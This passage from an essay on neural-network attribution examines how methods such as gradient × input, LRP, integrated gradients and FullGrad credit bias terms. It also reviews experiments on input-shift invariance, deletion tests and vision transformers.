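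One remedy is to put every network into a standard form before explaining it. Researchers do this for batch normalization by merging it into the preceding layer, a procedure known as canonization. This removes differences between a network that stores the normalization separately and one that does not. Canonization would not turn ReLU(x₁ + 5) − 5 back into x₁, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* notes that it leaves LRP's rules for products and softmax unchanged.

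### Moving the zero of the input scale

The local intercept does not depend on how the network is written, but it does depend on where the inputs have their zero. Suppose the network receives u₁ = x₁ − 1 and u₂ = x₂ − 1 instead of x₁ and x₂. To give the same output, it must now compute u₁ + u₂ + 2. The point (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), where gradient × input assigns zero to both inputs and the intercept is 2, so the whole output is now credited to the bias instead of the inputs.

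If a score is 3 plus 2 for every degree Celsius, then at 10 °C the score is 23, with 20 from the temperature and 3 from the bias. In Fahrenheit the same temperature is 50 degrees, and the same score splits into 55.6 from the temperature and −32.6 from the bias. The shares change because the two scales place zero at different temperatures, not because their degrees differ in size.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what such a change does to heatmaps. They trained a network of three layers with 1,024 ReLU neurons each on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their second network had the same weights but received the images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. For a constant m added to the inputs, they changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, which gives

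w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All pre-activations, predictions and gradients therefore stayed the same, and both networks were 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the heatmaps should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

| Heatmap unchanged | Heatmap changed |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient × input |
| Guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which trace the patterns that activate neurons | LRP |
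| Integrated gradients from a black image | Integrated gradients from an all-zero input |
| PatternAttribution | |

Gradient × input changed because it gives no credit to a pixel whose value is 0. Those pixels are the black background when values run from 0 to 1, but the brightest strokes of the digit when values run from −1 to 0, where the background can get a good deal of credit.

The LRP formula in this experiment leaves the bias out of the denominator. Including it would not have kept the attributions from changing, because LRP would then equal gradient × input, which also changed. With the bias included, LRP does not depend on how a ReLU network is written, but it still depends on how the inputs are coded.

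The black reference image passed because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. They then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, again adjusting the biases to cancel it. A uniform black reference could not match that shift, and the checkerboard showed up in the heatmaps of integrated gradients, LRP and gradient × input. PatternAttribution still passed because it uses the covariance between each input and a neuron's output, estimated from the training data, and adding a constant to an input does not change that covariance.

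In their last test, Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift to the input that would make gradient × input produce a drawing of a cat. They calculated the shift, m, by dividing the desired attributions by the gradient and subtracting the original image, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps of every attribution method they tried except PatternAttribution. A person looking at a digit would notice a cat, but the researchers doubt that anyone would catch the same manipulation in a model of language or sound.

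### Can the reference move too?

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, replies that the experiment moved the inputs but not the zero reference, and says that holding the reference constant "lacks fairness". Tan repeated the experiment with a shift of 0.5, moved the zero reference by the same amount, and recovered the original explanation.

Tan seems to report that, for a cross-shaped shift, moving the reference did not recover the original attributions. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for integrated gradients. If the input and the reference both move by m, the difference between them is unchanged, and the gradient at each point on the line between them equals the old gradient at the corresponding point. The attributions must then be identical whatever the shape of m, so the failure probably came from something else in the experiment.

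*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the corresponding axiom, affine scale invariance. Converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change the attributions, as long as one also converts the reference and adjusts the model to match. In the temperature example, with the freezing point of water as the reference, the temperature has an attribution of 20 on either scale. By this standard, the all-zero reference failed because 0 stood for a different shade of grey in each network.

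The reply works for integrated gradients, but it creates a problem for methods that claim to need no reference. Gradient × input can also recover its old attributions if one subtracts m from the shifted inputs before multiplying, but that amounts to choosing a reference. The biases' shares, which Srinivas and Fleuret preferred because they need no reference, also depend on where the input's zero is set. In the saturation example at x = 0.5, measuring x from 1 instead of 0 changes the input's share from 0.5 to −0.5 and the hidden bias's share from −1 to 0.

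Some inputs have a natural zero, such as the force between foot and ground, which is 0 when the foot is in the air. When zero is only a convention, an all-zero reference can give counterintuitive attributions, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). If a linear model codes women as 0 and men as 1, sex gets no credit for predictions about women, or for predictions about men if the codes are reversed. The paper notes that the coding makes no difference when the reference is the average.

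Tan derives the reference from the network itself, choosing the input for which the predicted class is least certain, as measured by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. This point shifts with the input scale, so the choice of reference does not depend on how the inputs are coded, though the chosen input may mean nothing to the person asking for the explanation.

### This function or this network?

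People who use integrated gradients or Shapley values can say they explain the function once they have stated a reference, because the same function then gives the same attributions however the network stores its constants. Training without biases gives a similar guarantee for gradient × input, but only on the scale used in training. If pixel values from 0 to 1 are shifted to run from −1 to 0, a bias-free network trained on the original values needs biases in its first layer to make the same predictions.

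Dividing biases among the inputs neuron by neuron is harder to defend. In the longer form of x₁ + x₂, equal division gives 3.5 and −1.5, and nothing in the function corresponds to that difference. Dividing the local intercept as a whole avoids this problem here because the intercept is zero. But when the intercept is not zero, the function does not determine each input's share.

People who list each bias separately can defend the total as a fact about the function on a given input scale. They can defend the individual shares only if they aim to explain the particular network as well as its function. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* has this aim, and seeks explanations "specific to a given network" because they can help people decide which networks are safe to deploy.

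On this view, the shares of 5 and −5 are worth reporting. Without the second neuron, the bias of 5 sets the point, x₁ = −5, below which the output stops depending on x₁. Even with that neuron, the two forms respond differently to edits. Deleting the hidden neuron lowers the output at (1, 1) from 2 to −4, and storing its bias as 4.9 instead of 5 lowers it by 0.1. An engineer compressing the network needs to know this, but a doctor asking why a patient's score is high does not, and could reasonably object if the explanation changed because an engineer had merged two layers.

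Explaining a particular network does not justify the attributions of 1.71 and 0.29, though. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1 in the longer form, just as it does in the shorter one. A faithful description of the network can include that its hidden neuron outputs 6 and that 5 of this comes from a bias, but crediting x₁ with part of that 5 misdescribes both the network and the function.

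## Whether counting biases makes heatmaps more faithful

In a network with two inputs, we can show by arithmetic that a method has credited an input with part of a bias. Nobody can check a large image network this way, so researchers test its heatmaps by experiment. They call a heatmap faithful if the pixels it ranks highly are the ones the network relied on. If leaving out the biases distorts this ranking, heatmaps that count them should do better in these experiments.

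### Two ways to delete pixels

The most common test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions, usually by painting them black, and records how much the network's output changes. A large change counts as evidence that the heatmap is faithful. In the earlier network with neurons A and B, LRP that leaves biases out of its totals ranks pixel 1 first, but deleting pixel 1 lowers the score far less than deleting pixel 2, so the test detects the error.

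The pixel-deletion test is less reliable for photographs, because blacking out pixels creates sharp edges that can confuse a network wherever they are. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried the test on VGG-16, several methods changed the output about as much as deleting pixels at random. They therefore reversed the test, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first and counting a small change in output as a success. They argue that this partly separates the effect of the edges from that of losing important content.

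The other test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset and trains a new network on the result. Because the new network can adapt to the black pixels during training, low accuracy probably means that the deleted pixels contained useful information. But the new network may also learn from cues that the original network did not use, including the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a heatmap marks a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network may learn to recognize the hole, which would give an accurate heatmap a poor score.

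### How FullGrad did

FullGrad, which adds maps of the bias shares to the gradient × input map, did best in both tests. In the first test, Srinivas and Fleuret deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured how much the output of a VGG-16 with batch normalization changed. The output changed less when they used FullGrad's ranking than when they used rankings from the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

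The remove-and-retrain test used the CIFAR-100 dataset and a nine-layer VGG network, with results averaged over three runs. A squared version of SmoothGrad, which had done well on this test before, replaced the original. Deleting the pixels that FullGrad ranked highest reduced the retrained network's accuracy the most.

The results on handwritten digits were less clear. In one experiment, they tried to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that supported 8 and counted against 3, then measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. In another, they again deleted the lowest-ranked pixels and measured the change in output as a fraction of the original output. They ran FullGrad with and without absolute values, and neither version rescaled each filter's map as the standard one does.

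| Method | Shift from 8 to 3 (higher is better) | Output change, 50% deleted (lower is better) | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad with signs | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Keeping the signs gave the best result for turning an 8 into a 3, which makes sense because that task depends on distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it. But it beat the plain gradient by only 1, and the standard deviations for the four attribution methods were between 18 and 21, so the lead is weak evidence that keeping the signs works better.

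Integrated gradients did best on the deletion test, probably because the digits are on a black background, as Srinivas and Fleuret suspect. With a black reference, the method gives background pixels no credit, so the test deletes them first, and replacing them with black leaves the image unchanged. Gradient × input would have the same advantage if black is zero. FullGrad can lose this advantage because it adds bias maps, which can give credit to the background.

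The main gap in the experiments on photographs is that they did not compare FullGrad with a version that leaves out the biases. FullGrad combines maps from many layers, while the other methods tested use either the gradient at the input or a single late layer. Its lead could therefore come from the biases or from combining layers.

### Bias maps against activity maps

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* tries to separate these two explanations. Grabska-Barwińska replaced each layer's bias map with an activity map, computed by multiplying each neuron's output by the derivative of the score with respect to that output.

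The two kinds of map can look quite different. Earlier, a filter with a bias of 2 had bias shares of 0, 3 and −1 at three positions, because the derivatives there were 0, 1.5 and −0.5. Suppose its outputs at these positions are 0, 4 and 0.2. The activity map's values are then 0, 6 and −0.1. The third position is a third as strong as the second in the bias map but only a sixtieth as strong in the activity map. Because the bias is the same at every position, the bias map varies only with the derivative. The activity map also varies with how strongly the filter responded.

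Grabska-Barwińska also changed the deletion test. She deleted pixels, lowest-ranked first, until the network changed its decision, and recorded how much of the image's signal (the Euclidean norm of its pixel values) she had removed. She then repeated the deletion on the same photograph using heatmaps that the same method had produced for other photographs. If the photograph's own heatmap does no better than the others, its score does not depend on the content of the image.

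Even when the heatmaps belonged to other photographs, she could delete more of an image before the decision changed if the heatmaps were smoother. Srinivas and Fleuret compared their methods with random pixels, which does not control for smoothness. FullGrad enlarges small maps from inside the network, so smoothness may explain part of its lead over the noisier gradient maps.

In VGG-16, the activity maps beat the bias maps at every layer, with p-values ranging from below 10⁻⁵ at the third layer to below 10⁻¹³⁰ at the last. The advantage is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it could still be small. Summing the activity maps of just the top three layers beat Grabska-Barwińska's version of FullGrad, and including more layers helped further. With all the layers, she could delete about 15% more of the signal than with the wrong heatmaps. Adding the gradient × input map made the result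 worse. She concludes that FullGrad succeeds because it combines layers, not because its shares add up exactly to the score.

That is a plausible reading, but her FullGrad differs from the published method. She added up the bias shares of all the filters in a layer before taking absolute values, so positive and negative shares at the same position could cancel. The published method processes each filter's map separately. Grabska-Barwińska objects that processing them separately gives too much weight to late layers, which have many filters but coarse maps. She may be right, but her experiment does not show that the published FullGrad would have done worse.

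The networks also differed. Her VGG-16 barely needed its biases, while the network in the FullGrad experiments also had implicit biases from batch normalization. Bias maps may be more informative in a network that depends more on its biases.

The experiment is also not a clean comparison between counting biases and ignoring them, because a neuron's output already includes its own bias and the effects of earlier ones. In a ReLU network, a layer's activity map therefore adds up to the total of gradient × input plus the shares of all the biases up to that layer. For example, in the network with output ReLU(x + 2) + 2·ReLU(3x − 6) + 1, the hidden neurons output 5 and 3 at x = 3, so their activity shares are 5 and 6, for a total of 11. Gradient × input is 21 and the two hidden biases have shares of 2 and −12, and these three numbers also add up to 11.

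So activity maps also include the biases, but mix them with the inputs' contributions. The experiment shows that one can rank pixels well without separate bias maps, but not that one can ignore the biases altogether.

### Heatmaps after removing the biases

A second experiment by Grabska-Barwińska comes closer to testing whether completeness matters. She compared heatmaps from an ordinary ResNet-50 with heatmaps from the version she had retrained without biases, in which gradient × input and every activity map each sum to the score.

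When the maps kept their signs, removing the biases improved them at most layers, with p-values from below 10⁻⁹ at layer 2 to below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at layer 9. In the original network, large regions of the activity maps often had the opposite sign from the one expected, and this happened less without biases. But removing the biases did not improve the maps from the top two layers, which were the best in this network.

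With absolute values, removing the biases made little difference. The median difference between the networks with and without biases was zero for the best maps and for gradient × input. The gradient × input result is the most relevant to the case for completeness, because removing the biases made the method complete, yet it ranked the pixels no better. The choice of layer mattered much more. Compared with wrong heatmaps, the maps from the top two layers allowed an extra 10% of the image to be deleted, while the plain gradient allowed an extra 2%.

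The comparison is limited because the two networks have different weights. Their activity maps were similar in the top two layers, but the correlation was only about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer. An explanation of the retrained network might therefore differ from one of the original because the networks work differently. The results show that completeness alone does not guarantee a better ranking, but they leave open the effect of changing only how a method handles the biases of a fixed network.

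### Vision transformers

In transformers, products and layer normalization keep the full-gradient shares from adding up to the score. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the score and the sum of the attributions on 100 ImageNet photographs. The gap averaged 8.3 for gradient × input and 11.0 for FullGrad across seven vision transformers, so adding the bias shares moved the total further from the score.

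Integrated gradients had a gap of 6.2, although it is complete in theory. The output of layer normalization barely depends on the scale of its input, so nearly all of the change in the model's output along the line from an all-zero reference happens very close to zero, where 50 evenly spaced steps can miss it. When Mehri and colleagues applied LibraGrad, their correction to the backward pass, FullGrad's gap fell to 0.0.

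For their main comparisons, they used FullGrad+, which combines FullGrad's bias maps with an activity map for each layer's input, the two kinds of map that Grabska-Barwińska compared. FullGrad+ is not complete, even with the correction, because the activity maps count the same credit repeatedly. In the small network at x = 3, FullGrad's shares add up to the output of 12, while FullGrad+ adds the hidden layer's 11 to reach 23. This repeated counting does no harm if the aim is only to rank the pixels.

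Their deletion test removes the most highly ranked patches first and records the network's accuracy as more of them disappear. Where the network allows it, they leave these patches out of its input instead of painting them black, which avoids artificial edges and also works for patches that are already black. The score is 100 minus the average accuracy, so higher is better. They also compared the heatmaps with outlines of the objects. These are the averages over the seven networks:

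| Method | Deletion, ordinary gradients | Deletion, LibraGrad | Match with outlines, ordinary gradients | Match with outlines, LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | – | 38.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

LibraGrad raised the average score of every gradient-based method it was tested on, but not the score on every network. For example, with a variant of Grad-CAM on DeiT3-H, the match with the outlines fell from 60.3 to 46.7. This measure is weaker evidence of faithfulness than deletion, since a network might recognize a boat partly by the water around it.

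These gains come from correcting how credit flows through the network, so they are not evidence that the biases' shares improve a heatmap. For that, Mehri and colleagues removed one component of the corrected FullGrad+ at a time on a single network, EVA2-S:

| Version | Deletion | Match with outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Without the bias terms | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| Without the correction for activation functions | 71.6 | 79.3 |
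| Without the correction for attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Without the correction for layer normalization | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Without any correction | 48.0 | 51.5 |

Removing the bias terms worsened each measure by 0.2 points, with reported standard deviations of up to 0.1 for deletion and 0.3 for the outlines. Mehri and colleagues conclude that implementations can leave out the bias terms without severe consequences. That seems right for ranking patches in this network, but the activity maps still include the effects of earlier biases, as they did in Grabska-Barwińska's experiment. Both results suggest that separate bias maps add little once a heatmap combines activity from several layers.

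### What a ranking can't show

Deletion tests use only the ranking of the pixels. For the neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 and a bias of 9.9, attributions of 6 and 4 get the same score as attributions of 0.06 and 0.04, even though they are 100 times larger, because both pairs rank the first input above the second. Counting the bias can therefore change the score only when it changes the ranking, as it does with neurons A and B.

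Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, make this objection to deletion tests in general. They also argue that such a test is itself an attribution method, because it assigns a score to the pixels it deletes. On their view, a good result shows only that the heatmap matches the output of another attribution method. This goes a little too far, since the test does measure how the network's output changes, though only under one particular way of altering the image.

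They propose a different measure, based on how a heatmap changes as important or unimportant parts of the image disappear and whether it highlights the right picture among four. But they keep only the positive attributions and divide them by the largest before calculating the score, so attributions of 6 and 4 would still get the same score as 0.06 and 0.04.

In Vukadin and colleagues' results for a VGG network, LRP's stabilized rule scored 0.300 and gradient × input scored 0.352 in a deletion test that fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours (lower is better). They treat the bias as the weight of an input that always equals 1, which includes it in LRP's total. With a small stabilizer, the two methods should then agree almost exactly in a ReLU network, so the gap is puzzling. It could come from a larger stabilizer or from software that handles some biases differently, but the scores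 alone are not enough to identify the cause.

### An experiment that changes only the treatment of biases

A cleaner experiment would change only the treatment of the biases, keeping the network, the images and the way of drawing heatmaps fixed. LRP suits this because it can include the biases in its totals, leave them out, or divide each bias equally among a neuron's inputs. Researchers could run the experiment on a VGG-16 with batch normalization and on one without, merging the normalization into the neighbouring layers so that its implicit biases count too. As a control, heatmaps made for other photographs would show how much of each score comes from smoothness.

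They could also add biases of a known size by replacing a ReLU's output h with ReLU(h + 5) − 5, as in the longer form of x₁ + x₂. The network would still compute the same function, so any change in the heatmap would come from the method. If LRP leaves the biases out of its totals, the distortion should increase as the 5 is raised to 50 or 500. They could then compare the size at which the ranking starts to get worse with the biases in ordinary trained networks, which would show how much the problem matters in practice.

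Checking the size of the attributions would require a separate test. Ancona and colleagues' test, which removes random sets of features, is close to what is needed, but it uses correlations, which stay the same if every attribution is 100 times too large. Subtracting the actual change in output from the sum of the removed features' attributions would show the error. For the first input of the neuron with a bias of 9.9, an attribution of 6 would be wrong by 5.94. The test should replace deleted pixels with values from the method's reference input, because otherwise it would penalize attributions that are correct for that reference.

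Deleting pixels cannot check the bias's share, because the biases stay in place. One could instead change a bias by 1% and see whether the output changes by 1% of the bias's share. In the small network at x = 3, the bias of −6 has a share of −12, and changing the bias to −5.94 raises the output by 0.12, as it should. In a ReLU network, the full-gradient shares must pass this test as long as no neuron switches on or off. A failure could therefore expose a programming error, such as a wrongly calculated share for a batch normalization constant. But passing would not show whether to credit the bias itself or the inputs that let it reach the output.
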